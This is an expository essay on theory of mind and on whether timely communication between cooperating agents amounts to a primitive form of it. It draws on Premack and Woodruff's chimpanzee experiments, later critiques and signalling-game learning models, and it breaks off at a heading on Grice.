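# Theory of mind in cooperating artificial agents, and whether timely communication amounts to it

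## The concept of theory of mind and the claim about timely communication

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as goals, knowledge and beliefs, to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. A driver uses it when she brakes because she thinks the cyclist ahead has not seen her car. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called the capacity a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the system of inferences can be used to predict what others will do. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the definition largely unchanged, as Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) note in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*.

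People who build cooperating agents, such as robots sharing a floor or programs sharing a task, have a practical reason to care about theory of mind. Such agents waste effort when they tell each other what both already know, and they fail when one withholds information the other needs. An agent that speaks when its partner needs to hear something, and acts sensibly on what it hears, looks as if it understands its partner. One could even argue that it already has a primitive theory of mind. Whether it does depends on what abilities an agent needs to time its messages well.

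A simple example is two robots, A and B, that work on the same warehouse floor. Robot A detects that a fallen pallet has blocked an aisle. Robot B may be heading there, and A can reach B by radio.

### What one agent can attribute to another

At a minimum, A could attribute to B the goal of reaching the loading dock. Premack and Woodruff thought purpose was the state that people impute most widely, and they described a reduced theory of mind, which they called empathy, that imputes only purpose. An observer with this theory works out the other's goal, then predicts that the other will do what the observer would do in its place. In the warehouse, A knows about the pallet and would go round it, so A would wrongly expect B to go round it too.

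To do better, A has to take into account what B can perceive, which depends partly on geometry. Here, a row of shelves blocks the pallet from B's camera. But if B drove past the pallet a minute ago, B still knows about it even though its camera now points elsewhere. A can credit B with that knowledge only if A keeps some record of where B has been. Ignorance attribution requires A to represent that B does not know about the pallet, which is different from A having no representation of whether B knows.

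Ignorance also differs from false belief, a belief that does not match the world. B may have no information about the aisle, or its map may wrongly show the aisle as clear. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a text game in which a character can miss events and still have true beliefs. Characters watch objects go into containers, and they leave and re-enter the room. In some rounds, somebody moves an object while a teammate is outside and then puts everything back. The teammate still believes the truth, so there is nothing worth telling it. The same would be true if a pallet fell and was removed while B was charging.

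An animal may be able to make some of these attributions and not others. Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, reviewed the evidence thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper. They found solid support for chimpanzees understanding the goals, perception and knowledge of others, but no evidence at the time that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. They called this combination a "perception-goal psychology".

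Attributions can also nest, as when A considers what B thinks A knows. The depth of nesting is called the order of theory of mind. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* gives a working definition of these orders for simulated agents. A zero-order agent cannot represent its partner's mental states. It learns how its partner reacts by trying actions and remembering the results, as a person might learn to use an unlabelled coffee machine. A first-order agent models its partner as a zero-order agent, a second-order agent models its partner as a first-order agent, and so on.

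Logicians write K<sub>B</sub>(p) for "B knows that p". Let p be "the aisle is blocked". A's own knowledge, K<sub>A</sub>(p), involves no theory of mind and counts as zero order. Once B acknowledges a warning from A, A knows that B knows, which is first order and written K<sub>A</sub>(K<sub>B</sub>(p)). Since the warning came from A, B also knows that A knows. A can know that too, which is second order and written K<sub>A</sub>(K<sub>B</sub>(K<sub>A</sub>(p))). The numbering varies between authors. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tasks for simulated robots, lists formulas of these three depths as orders 1, 2 and 3. It goes no deeper because people also find further nesting hard. Premack and Woodruff estimate that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. K covers only knowledge. False beliefs need a separate operator, because nobody can know something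 false.

### The false-belief test

In the classic test of theory of mind, a child has to recognize that someone else holds a false belief. In the version that Gurney and colleagues describe, the child watches a short scene with two dolls. Sally hides a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket. According to Leslie (1994), children understand why by about age four.

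If Sally had watched the move, the child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble's actual location, without considering what Sally believes. Predicting from her belief gives a different answer only when her belief is false. The same test works in the warehouse. B passes the open aisle at nine, the pallet falls at ten, and at eleven A has to predict B's route. If A predicts from the current state of the floor, it will expect B to take a detour, but if it predicts from B's belief, it will expect B to drive into the aisle.

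This is a high standard. A robot could track its partner's goal and what its partner has seen, and be very useful to its partner, without meeting the standard.

### Two senses of "primitive"

This explains the interest in a primitive theory of mind, where "primitive" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is a minimal, early form of the capacity, which tracks a few facts about a partner, such as its goal or what it has seen, without a full account of its beliefs. The chimpanzee's perception-goal psychology would qualify, as would a robot that learned to predict a partner robot's behaviour, including whether the partner could see a green circle from where it stood. Columbia University's 2021 announcement *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* quotes a description of that ability as "perhaps a primitive form of empathy".

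"Primitive" can also mean a basic building block, in the way that a point is a primitive of geometry. In the simulations of de Weerd and colleagues, for example, a second-order agent makes predictions by running a first-order model of its partner, which itself runs a zero-order model, so the simplest model is a component of the most elaborate one. An ability can be primitive in one sense and not in the other. A driver's habit of honking at blind corners may be minimal, but a driver who starts to think about what others can see may drop the habit instead of building on it. The claim about timely communication concerns the minimal form, not whether richer social abilities grow out of it.

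### Timely communication and three designs for robot A

Timely communication depends on both the sender and the receiver. The sender must send the message when the partner lacks the information and can still use it. The receiver must act before the information is out of date, which in a busy warehouse may be a matter of minutes. The receiver must also respond to the message's meaning by acting in a way that suits the situation it describes. If the message reports a blocked aisle, a robot heading there should take a detour, while a robot parked at the far end of the building should carry on as before. A robot that stopped at every radio signal would be responding to the signal regardless of its meaning.

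Timely communication requires that the sender could have kept quiet. Gärdenfors (2007), in *The Cognitive and Communicative Demands of Cooperation*, reserves the word "communication" for cases where an individual chooses, consciously or not, to send a signal. By this definition, a caterpillar whose bright colours warn of poison is signalling without communicating. In Ackerman's game, the player may tell a character something, ask for something, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, and a correct answer from the player's team adds one. When the teammate has to name what a container holds, the player should therefore pass if the teammate already has the right answer. The scenarios are balanced so that a player who always makes the same move succeeds half the time.

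Robot A could come to send timely messages in several ways. The simplest design, the announcer, radios every blockage it sees to everyone in range. B gets these warnings whenever it needs them, but also when it has just driven past the pallet and no longer needs them.

A second design, the estimator, estimates whether B needs a warning. Let g be the probability that B's errand leads through the aisle, u the probability that B is unaware of the pallet, s the number of seconds a warning would save B, and c the number of seconds lost by sending one. The estimator sends a warning when g × u × s is greater than c. Suppose g is 0.5, u is 0.8, s is 60 and c is 5. The product is 24, so A sends the warning. If A recalls that B passed the pallet a minute ago, u might drop to 0.05, which lowers the product to 1.5, and A stays silent. If B is already past the last turning, a warning would save no time,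 so s is zero and A also stays silent.

The recursive estimator does all this and also considers what B thinks A knows. Suppose B normally checks a ceiling camera before entering an aisle, but has just seen A come out of this one. B assumes A knows the aisle's condition, takes A's silence to mean the way is clear, and skips the check. The plain estimator expects the usual check and sends no warning, whereas the recursive estimator can foresee that B will skip it and sends one. Designers of language model agents have begun to ask for such reasoning explicitly. A prompt in *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), an evaluation of how agents manage private information, requires each agent to work out silently what every other agent knows, wants and thinks "about me" before it acts.

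### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that timely communication is evidence of theory of mind. Well-timed messages are evidence only to the extent that an agent with theory of mind is more likely to send them than an agent without it. In a warehouse where B always needs the warning, the announcer and the estimator send identical messages, so the messages are not evidence either way. If B sometimes knows already, the announcer can be identified because it sends the warning anyway. Most of the evidence therefore comes from whether an agent stays silent when its teammate doesn't need a message. Consistent with this, Ackerman found that language models that had to act without reasoning first tended to tell a teammate the answer even when the teammate already believed the truth.

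Another advantage of using messages between working robots as evidence is that nobody asks robot A what B knows. Gurney and colleagues object that the question about Sally may itself prompt a child to think harder about the scene. But van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) point out in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that enough experience can stand in for reasoning about minds. In their example, the negotiation game Coloured Trails, a statistical model trained on records of human play did about as well as a model with explicit theory of mind. A robot with long practice in one warehouse might time its messages well for the same reason, so good timing is weaker evidence of theory of mind the more the test resembles the robot's training.

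A stronger claim is that timely communication requires information about what the partner can see, what it knows, what it is trying to do and what it can still do. The closest published claim is about communication in general. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that had no prior agreement about what their symbols meant. They concluded that, even in the simplest case, modelling the other agent was not enough for communication to emerge unless the model included that agent's intentions.

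The claim that theory of mind is necessary looks too strong in general. In the game that de Weerd and colleagues simulated, only the sender knows where the two players' tokens must end up, and it can inform the receiver only by how it moves its own token. Pairs of zero-order agents, which have no grasp of each other's goals, eventually settled on a code. Theory of mind made this faster: in one setting, zero-order pairs failed 771 rounds on average, against 49 when a zero-order sender had a first-order receiver. However, the receiver never knows the goal beforehand, so the sender never has a reason to stay silent. The result therefore bears on how messages get their meaning and hardly at all on when to send them.

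To time its messages well, A needs some information about B. If B's need for a warning varies and nothing in A varies with it, A's messages and silences can match the need only by luck. But the information required can be very little. A lamp on B's chassis that lights up when B is about to turn north carries information about B's goal, and a photocell could detect it.

The boldest claim is that timely communication is itself a primitive theory of mind, which is best treated as a position to test rather than as any particular author's thesis. The requirement just described does not establish this claim. With the rule "if B's lamp is lit and B has not passed the pallet since it fell, transmit", A would send timely messages that depend on B's situation. But this is a cue rule, which links observable cues directly to an action without representing B's mental state. Van der Meulen and colleagues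 would still not call this theory of mind, because they use the term to mean making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable states. In their example, one person opens a door for a colleague out of habit and another does so after working out what the colleague wants, and the colleague cannot tell the difference.

A defender of the bold claim can reply that the word "primitive" is meant to include agents that fall short of such reasoning, and that the rule does keep track of something B has not seen. Researchers disagree about the standard of proof, and some would accept this reply. On a generous reading, even A's one-bit memory of whether B has passed the pallet is a partner model, meaning an internal state that varies with the partner's situation and that the agent uses to predict or influence the partner. Under the cue rule, however, A uses that bit only to trigger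 the radio. The estimator could also use its figure for B's unawareness to predict that an unwarned B will soon be reversing out of the aisle, and keep clear of the entrance.

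## Premack's experiments with the chimpanzee Sarah

Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the term "theory of mind", faced the problem of telling a cue rule from an attribution of mental states when they tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. Sarah had lived in a laboratory since her first year, and had learned a simplified visual language and watched a lot of commercial television there. They wanted to know whether she made sense of people by inferring what they wanted and knew.

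To have a theory of mind in Premack and Woodruff's sense, Sarah had to infer something she could not observe and use it to predict behaviour. She could still have one if she attributed fewer mental states than people do, and sometimes attributed them on the wrong occasions. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, illustrates the inference with two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al may judge that Bert can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing blocks the view. If Al has a theory of mind, he treats Bert's seeing as a further fact, infers it from these conditions and uses it to explain why Bert runs away. Without a theory of mind, Al could still predict that Bert will run away if he has learned that chimpanzees do so in such conditions.

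### The videotaped problems

Earlier researchers had given chimpanzees problems to solve, but Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah a human with a problem. In each of four thirty-second videotapes, an actor in a cage tried to get some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in the other three, with nothing, a box, or a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer froze the end of the tape on the screen, handed Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he could not give away the answer. One photograph showed the actor solving the problem, for example by stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell, and the trainer came back and told her whether she was right.

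She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on her first three tries at the problem with the cement blocks, and she got the next three right. Premack and Woodruff suspected that a chimpanzee is too strong to see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. She got each of the other problems right six times out of six, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening by guessing on any one problem. She was right on those problems from the start, so she didn't need to learn the answers from the trainer. She also couldn't have chosen by matching the objects in the photographs to those in the tape, because every scene contained all of them.

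That left three explanations. The first was association: Sarah recognized a familiar sequence of events and chose the picture that completed it. The second was empathy, a reduced theory of mind in which Sarah attributed a purpose to the actor and then chose what she would do in his place. The third was a fuller theory of mind, in which she inferred that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. All three predict the same choice of photographs. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the sequences were familiar enough for association to explain her choices, since Sarah had often stretched for things outside her cage and climbed to reach things on the ceiling.

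Premack and Woodruff still doubted that association was a complete explanation, because it is hard to explain responses to unfamiliar sequences that way. Defenders of association usually reply that the new case resembles an old one. Premack and Woodruff thought this reply was empty for language, since people understand sentences with structures they have never encountered. But they accepted that an animal's expectations in very familiar situations come from association.

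Their next four problems did not involve food. An actor struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or tried to wash the floor with a hose not properly attached to the tap. Sarah made no errors when the photographs showed a key, a burning paper wick for lighting the heater, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose. Premack and Woodruff set aside the results for the cord and the hose because those photographs resembled something on the tape, but a key looks nothing like a man struggling to leave a cage.

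Premack and Woodruff then made the choices harder by showing each object in three conditions. The key was intact, twisted or broken, and the wick was unlit, burning or burnt out. The cord and the hose were attached, unattached, or attached but cut. Sarah made one error in eight choices (the article's text gives twelve, which the printed errata correct). Her error was choosing the twisted key, which they blamed on the small size of the prints.

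Sarah evidently knew which object would help and what condition it had to be in. She could not have done this by choosing the most familiar picture, because an unlit or burnt-out wick must have been as familiar to her as a burning one. She had never done any of these jobs herself, but she had watched her trainers do them day after day, so she could have chosen the burning wick because it completed a sequence she knew. The results are impressive evidence of what Sarah understood about heaters and keys, but much weaker evidence of what she thought the actor understood.

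### Liked and disliked actors

If Sarah was imagining herself in the actor's place, it should not have mattered who the actor was. Premack and Woodruff therefore filmed new problems of the first kind, four with Keith, her favourite trainer, and four with an acquaintance they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. Each tape came with a "good" photograph, in which the actor solved the problem, and a "bad" one. One bad photograph showed a rod too short to reach the food, and the rest showed accidents in which the actor put his foot through the box, fell over it, or lay on the floor covered in cement blocks. This time the trainer approved whatever Sarah chose.

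Sarah chose the good photograph eight times out of eight for Keith and two times out of eight for Bill. She might just have liked certain pictures, so Premack and Woodruff repeated the test with an extra bad photograph unrelated to the problem on the tape. She chose the good photograph seven times out of eight for Keith and once for Bill. But three of the seven bad photographs she chose for Bill were irrelevant, which suggests that she did find some pictures appealing in themselves. In a final round of twelve trials, all with Bill, Premack and Woodruff always offered two bad photographs that she had liked about equally. She chose a bad one ten times, and nine of the ten were relevant to the problem.

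Premack and Woodruff concluded that these results gave the empathy explanation no support. The results are also hard to explain by association, unless Sarah had often seen Bill have accidents. However, Premack and Woodruff preferred to interpret her choices as what she would like to see happen to each man. If so, her choices here were preferences, and they reveal little about how she made predictions in the earlier experiments, if she made any. She also didn't need to attribute any knowledge to Bill, only to recognize what he was trying to do and which mishap would stop him.

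### Testing for attributions of knowledge

Premack and Woodruff tested whether Sarah would attribute different knowledge to different people. They filmed a four-year-old girl and a woman, both strangers to Sarah, facing the same six tasks, such as matching shapes and remembering which container held an apple. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each of them, although she might have been expected to choose more failures for the girl. An observer might make the same choices by considering only what she would do herself, or by using an excellent theory of mind. The second explanation is possible because children of four and a half can do all six tasks, which Premack and Woodruff recalled too late.

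They also designed a test called the embedded videotape, which they had not yet run. Sarah would watch a tape of an observer, O, who is watching a tape of a participant, P. On O's screen, P stands in a locked cage and searches through a large set of keys while a lion edges forward. The tape stops, and O has to choose between a photograph in which P escapes and one in which the lion gets him. Sarah's tape then stops too, and she has to choose between a photograph of O picking the escape and one of O picking the lion.

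Earlier scenes would have shown Sarah whether O likes P. The actors would be strangers to her, so that her own feelings about them could not determine her answers, and the earlier scenes would not resemble the test. If, across many pairs, she had O rescue people he liked and abandon those he disliked, Premack and Woodruff would conclude that she attributed attitudes to O. In another version, P takes a reasoning test, and Sarah has to predict whether O expects P to pass. Her own view of P's abilities would not be enough to predict this, since O may be a child who does not know what adults or other children can do.

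The design is meant to test what Sarah knows about somebody else's mind, not what she knows about cages. But in the version with the lion, she might still succeed by using a cue rule. She could have learned that people who treat someone badly keep doing so, without supposing that those people feel anything.

### Mental-state attribution as a "primitive" act

Premack and Woodruff asked who could watch a man jump for bananas without thinking that he wants them, and suggested positivists and children too young to follow the scene. Positivists, who are trained to separate data from inference, might report only that the man is jumping with his arm extended towards the bananas. But Premack and Woodruff thought that even a positivist first sees the scene as everybody else does and then suppresses the inference. When the young children describe a picture story with the pictures out of order, they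 list a man, a dog and a tree, while an older child would explain that the dog is running away because it is afraid. Premack and Woodruff concluded that attributing mental states is "not a sophisticated or advanced act, but a primitive one".

"Primitive" here means that the inference comes first and needs no teaching, not that it is the minimal form of a capacity or a building block for richer ones. Premack and Woodruff compared it to the way people assume that one event caused another because it came just before. A careful person learns to hold back that assumption and check other cases. An inference can be primitive in this sense and still be quite elaborate. The argument depends on how human and perhaps chimpanzee minds work, so it gives no reason to expect a robot to attribute mental states, since the easiest design for a robot may well be a photocell and a lamp.

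Premack and Woodruff added, half in jest, that the ape could only be a mentalist, because "he is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". Explaining behaviour without mental states requires suppressing a natural way of thinking, and they doubted that an ape could do this, though they did not claim that the natural way must be correct. They guessed that the ability to attribute wants comes before the ability to attribute knowledge, both in evolution and in childhood, and that chimpanzees might have only the first.

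### Dennett, Bennett and Harman

In comments published by the journal, several philosophers noted that Sarah's success might reflect her own knowledge rather than anything she attributed to the actor. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) credits Daniel Dennett and others with pointing out that the state of the world is often enough to predict what somebody will do. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, for example, the marble's location would be enough to predict where Sally would look. Sarah knew that keys open cages, and she never had to consider an actor on the tapes who believed otherwise.

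The solution was to test predictions about what somebody with a false belief will do. Gilbert Harman suggested a version for chimpanzees. One chimpanzee watches an experimenter move a banana from one pot to another, while a second, which had seen the banana in the first pot, is distracted. The Sally and Anne test grew out of this line of thought.

Dennett also wanted the evidence to come from natural reactions. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) point out that he did not mean the questioning of children that later became standard. His example was a puppet show in which Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience know that she isn't, and they squeal with delight before Punch finds out, without anyone asking them what he believes.

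Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, disputed the distinction between empathy and theory of mind, arguing that Sarah cannot predict what the actor will do from his wish for bananas alone. She must also suppose that he perceives where they are. For the same reason, Bennett rejected the guess that attributions of wants come before attributions of knowledge. We can infer what somebody wants from their behaviour only if we assume something about what they think, and we can infer what they think only if we assume something about what they want. Explaining behaviour by combining wants and beliefs risks fitting any behaviour at all. In *Reading minds in behaviour*, Bennett gives an example of an absurd explanation that a theory needs some principled way to exclude, in which an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought that a scream would make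 the eagle drop dead. If Bennett is right that wants cannot be inferred without assumptions about beliefs, a robot that tracked only its partner's goal would be relying on an unstated assumption about what the partner knows, usually that it knows whatever the robot knows.

Bennett was also uneasy about the photographs. Interpreting Sarah's choices requires knowing what she took her task to be, and Premack and Woodruff described her as predicting in one experiment and expressing a preference in the next. He proposed avoiding this difficulty with a coordination problem, in which one party's best action depends on what the other will do. The chimpanzee would first learn that her partner shared her aims and was willing to cooperate. Then what she did to get what she wanted would show what she expected her partner to do. A warehouse with two robots would suit this proposal well.

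Bennett also wanted the tests to concern particular facts. Whether Sarah thinks a man knows that heaters need plugging in depends on years of unrecorded experience, but an experimenter can control whether she thinks he knows that this heater is unplugged. For example, she could see somebody turn a key while the man looks away, or remove a box while a screen blocks his view. Such changes are new to her, so she is less likely to have learned the right response beforehand. If she copes with many of them, Bennett argued, the simplest way for her to predict what the man will do may be to consider what he believes, because predicting it from his behaviour alone would be dauntingly complex. Bennett could not tell whether this held for Sarah, because he did not know enough about the evidence available to her.

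In the same issue, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues described two chimpanzees that used symbols to ask each other for tools, and they credited the animals with understanding that they were communicating. Bennett replied that, on the concept of communication the researchers seemed to have in mind, an animal that asks for a stick intends the other to believe that it wants the stick. That requires a belief about a belief about a desire, and he thought the experiment did nothing to show that the chimpanzees had one. They knew that the symbols went with certain objects and that they could use this for practical purposes. The same objection applies to the claim that timely communication is itself a primitive theory of mind, because a meaningful request can get a suitable response without either party having any idea of what the other believes.

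### Premack's later views

According to Heyes, Premack published reservations about the conclusion in 1983 and 1988. Heyes also lists Premack's 1988 work among the studies that looked for signs that primates understand seeing, or its connection with knowing, and found none.

Premack (1990), in *The infant's theory of self-propelled objects*, kept the idea that attribution comes naturally but changed his account of its origin. He now treated theory of mind as one module of human social behaviour and looked for the origin of one part of it, the attribution of intention. He hypothesised that infants perceive intention directly when an object starts, stops or changes direction without being pushed. This requires the right stimulus, much as perceiving one ball as causing another to move does, but not repeated experience.

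Premack and two colleagues had tried a related idea on young children. One group watched a film in which two balls bounced together, one got stuck in a hole, and the other freed it. A second group saw the same events in reverse order. Once the children had lost interest, the balls swapped roles. As Premack had predicted, the swap revived the younger children's interest in the film that showed a rescue, which suggests that they cared which ball had helped the other. Older children reacted to the swap in both films, perhaps because they could put the events in order themselves.

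On this account, an observable cue triggers the attribution of intention, so the presence of a simple cue does not by itself show that a cue rule is at work. A cue rule links the cue directly to an action, whereas Premack's infant interprets what it sees and forms further expectations from that interpretation, for example that a ball that has received help will return the favour.

### Heyes's critique of the primate evidence

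Heyes reviewed twenty years of research on primates and found no convincing evidence of theory of mind. For each study, she asked whether the animals had the ability that the researchers reported and, if they did, whether it would indicate theory of mind. She argued that chance, association or reasoning about observable features could explain every case.

Heyes could explain Sarah's choices this way too, but only one at a time. Sarah might have chosen the photograph of the solution to the banana problem because a horizontal stick was prominent both there and in the tape of the bananas outside the cage. She might have chosen the burning wick because she associated the heater with the colour of fire. But Heyes acknowledged that no single explanation of this sort covered all of Sarah's results, and considered them arguably the strongest evidence in the field. A separate explanation for each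 success is not very satisfying, but it is hard to rule out with one animal and a few dozen trials.

Heyes did not accept that apes are too simple to be behaviourists, because an animal can respond to cues without a theory of behaviour or a theory of mind. She added that nobody had measured simplicity in a way that allowed a comparison and that, even if mentalism were simpler, it would take a further argument to show that evolution had favoured it here. This reply works well against the joke but less well against Bennett's argument that a long and varied series of successes would demand an unwieldy amount of behavioural reasoning. How much reasoning is needed depends on the series. A single observable cue is enough if every test involves a man with his back turned, but the animal needs more cue rules if he may also be behind a screen, asleep or out of the room.

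Heyes's review describes an experiment that tested whether chimpanzees could tell whose advice to follow. One trainer, called the Knower, hid food in one of four containers while another, the Guesser, was out of the room. Then each pointed to a container. Two of the four chimpanzees quickly learned to follow the Knower's advice. In the next stage, a third person hid the food while both trainers were present, but the Guesser had a paper bag over his head. Over thirty trials the chimpanzees did about as well as before, but they chose at random at first, so they may have just learned a new rule about paper bags. Heyes still thought the general method was promising. Her own proposed test of whether chimpanzees have the concept "see" also uses training followed by a switch to new conditions.

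Woodruff and Premack also studied how chimpanzees inform and mislead. A chimpanzee saw where an experimenter hid some food but could not reach it. A trainer then came in and searched wherever the animal seemed to indicate. A cooperative trainer gave the chimpanzee any food he found. When the trainer was a competitor, the chimpanzee got a reward only if the trainer searched the wrong container. After 120 trials, all four animals tended to indicate the right container to the cooperative trainer and an empty one to the competitor. Premack and Woodruff noticed that withholding information usually came before active misdirection. They were reluctant to call either lying, because they did not know what the animals thought the trainer knew.

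The two kinds of trainer wore different costumes. As Heyes pointed out, the chimpanzees may have wanted to give the competitor a false belief, or they may have learned which way to point for each costume. Mitchell and Anderson called her review of the work on deception misleading, but their own repetition of the experiment with capuchin monkeys gave evidence for the second possibility. Their results supported the idea that both honest and deceptive pointing can come from learning which response leads to a reward with each trainer.

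## How a message comes to guide the agent that receives it

The receiver of a message might learn how to respond in the same way that an animal can learn which way to point, by noticing what each trainer rewards. When robot B hears a warning from robot A and takes a detour, B may have worked out what A saw and what A wanted it to do, or it may just have a habit of taking detours after that sound. Simple models of learning show how much such a habit can accomplish.

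### Learning a code from rewards

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game for a sender and a receiver. The state of the world is random, and only the sender sees it. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. The signals have no meaning at the start. The smallest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. In the warehouse, the states could be a blocked aisle and a clear one. A can play a high or a low tone, and B can take a detour or go straight on. A code with high for blocked and low for clear would work perfectly, and so would the reverse.

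In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) uses a model of coloured balls in urns to explain how the players could arrive at a code without planning one. A has one urn for each state of the aisle, holding balls for the two tones. B has one urn for each tone, holding balls for the two acts. A draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the tone it represents. B then draws from the urn for that tone and performs the act drawn. Both players put their balls back and, if B's act was right, add another of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Otherwise the urns stay as they were. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats choices in proportion to the rewards they have brought.

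The table follows one possible run, starting with one ball of each kind in every urn.

| Round | Aisle | A's tone | B's act | B's high-tone urn (detour : straight) | B's low-tone urn (detour : straight) | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | blocked | high | detour | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | clear | high | detour | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 51.4% |
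| 3 | clear | low | straight | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 55.6% |
| 4 | blocked | high | detour | 3 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 58.7% |
| 5 | clear | low | straight | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 62.5% |

The first success is luck. In round 2, B avoids a clear aisle, so neither player gains anything. By the end of round 5, A's urn for a blocked aisle holds three high balls and one low ball, and its urn for a clear aisle holds one high ball and three low balls. If the aisle is blocked in round 6, B can succeed in two ways. Either A plays high and B takes a detour, with probability 3/4 × 3/4, or A plays low and B takes a detour anyway, with probability 1/4 × 1/4. Together these give B a 10/16, or 62.5%, chance of success. Once the right balls outnumber the wrong ones by 99 to 1 in every urn, the same calculation gives 98%.

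Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1, and that the players are equally likely to end up with either code. The game also has equilibria in which A ignores the aisle and B ignores the tones, because neither player gains by paying attention if the other does not. The proof shows that these equilibria are unstable, so the learners do not stay in them.

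By the end, B has stored four numbers that link tones to acts. None of them represents A, what A can see or what A wants. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players need not even know they are in a communication game. B would learn the same way if a sensor in the floor produced the tones.

Argiento and colleagues observed that the two players' urns always match. The number of detour balls in B's high-tone urn equals the number of high balls in A's blocked-aisle urn, because both grow in the same rounds. Anyone who looked into B's urns could therefore predict A's behaviour. But B uses them only to choose its own act, so they make up a cue rule and not a partner model, even though they happen to contain a record of A's habits.

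It is still reasonable to say that the tones have acquired a meaning. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes the probabilities of the states. For a signal m and states s, this is the sum over s of P(s|m) × log<sub>2</sub>(P(s|m)/P(s)). After round 5, a high tone raises the probability of a blocked aisle from 1/2 to 3/4, which is about 0.19 bits. In a finished code it raises the probability to 1, which is one full bit. But B might receive this information and still reliably do the wrong thing after each tone. Skyrms therefore adds that the players have transmitted information perfectly if the receiver acts as it would if it knew the state. B eventually meets this condition, which is very close to what responding to meaning requires.

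Hu and colleagues proved that in games with more states and signals, reinforcement learners can settle permanently on a flawed code. With three states and three signals, for example, the sender may use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals for the third. B is then right only two times out of three. The standard receiver also doesn't learn what the parts of a message mean. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, illustrates this with two senders who describe somebody's clothes, one signalling dress or suit and the other red or blue. The receiver learns a separate response to each of the four pairs of signals. If it loses one sender's information, the other's signal becomes useless to it, whereas a person who heard only "red" could still rule out the blue dress and the blue suit.

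Freeborn fixed this apparent failure of understanding without giving the receiver a model of the senders. One new receiver reinforces its response to each signal separately, and another learns from every combination of the available information. Both get partial information from partial messages, so a receiver can understand the parts of a message without representing anything about who sent it.

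### Why other learners needed to know their partner's rewards

The experiments of Lőrincz and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their agents needed to model a partner's intentions in a game that also has two states and two signals. The findings disagree because the game had different rules and the researchers meant something different by a model.

In the urn game, A has to send a signal and loses no reward by doing so. In the game that Lőrincz and colleagues studied, A can choose whether to speak and B can choose whether to listen, but speaking reduces A's reward and listening reduces B's. B then guesses the state, and both receive +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities that A says X in states 1 and 2, and let q<sub>X</sub> and q<sub>Y</sub> be the probabilities that B guesses state 1 after hearing X and Y. When A speaks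 and B listens, each has an expected reward of (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) × (q<sub>X</sub> − q<sub>Y</sub>), before the reductions for speaking and listening.

All four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so this reward was at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If a message carries a penalty of 0.1, A loses by speaking and B loses by listening. Both therefore learn to stop, usually before they have found, by chance, a code that earns more than the penalty. Urn learners don't have this problem because they cannot leave the game and failure carries no penalty, so a slight early preference has unlimited time to grow.

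Agents that modelled their partner overcame this problem. A "one-step" modeller had access to its partner's rewards, estimated from past rounds how the partner behaved, and calculated its own best response. Suppose B is slightly more likely to guess state 1 after X than after Y. A one-step A then says X every time it is in state 1, which gives B a consistent signal to learn from. A also decides whether to speak based on how often B listens, so it does not give up just because the current code is poor. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, pairs in which neither agent had such a model succeeded less often as the cost of communication rose, while pairs in which at least one agent had a model could succeed even at high cost.

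More modelling could also make coordination worse. A "two-step" modeller assumes its partner is a one-step modeller that will adapt to it. When both agents made this assumption, each kept to its initial leaning and waited for the other to follow. They agreed only when their leanings happened to match, which was about half the time.

The paper's title, which calls a mind model apparently necessary, is therefore broader than its result. The model covers the partner's rewards and some statistics about its behaviour, but not its beliefs. Lőrincz and colleagues also describe exceptions. If one agent has fixed habits, the other can learn the code from it. If the agents can assume that they receive the same reward, an ordinary learning method can succeed without a direct model of the partner, though slowly. The difficulty arises when both agents are still learning and have to establish a code while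 every attempt is penalised. A robot that joins a fleet with an established set of tones does not face this difficulty, so B's urns would be enough for it.

Unlike the urn game, their game resembles timely communication in that the sender can keep quiet. But A keeps quiet because of a general view that talking is not worthwhile, not because it judges that B already knows the answer.

### Grice and the recognition of intentions

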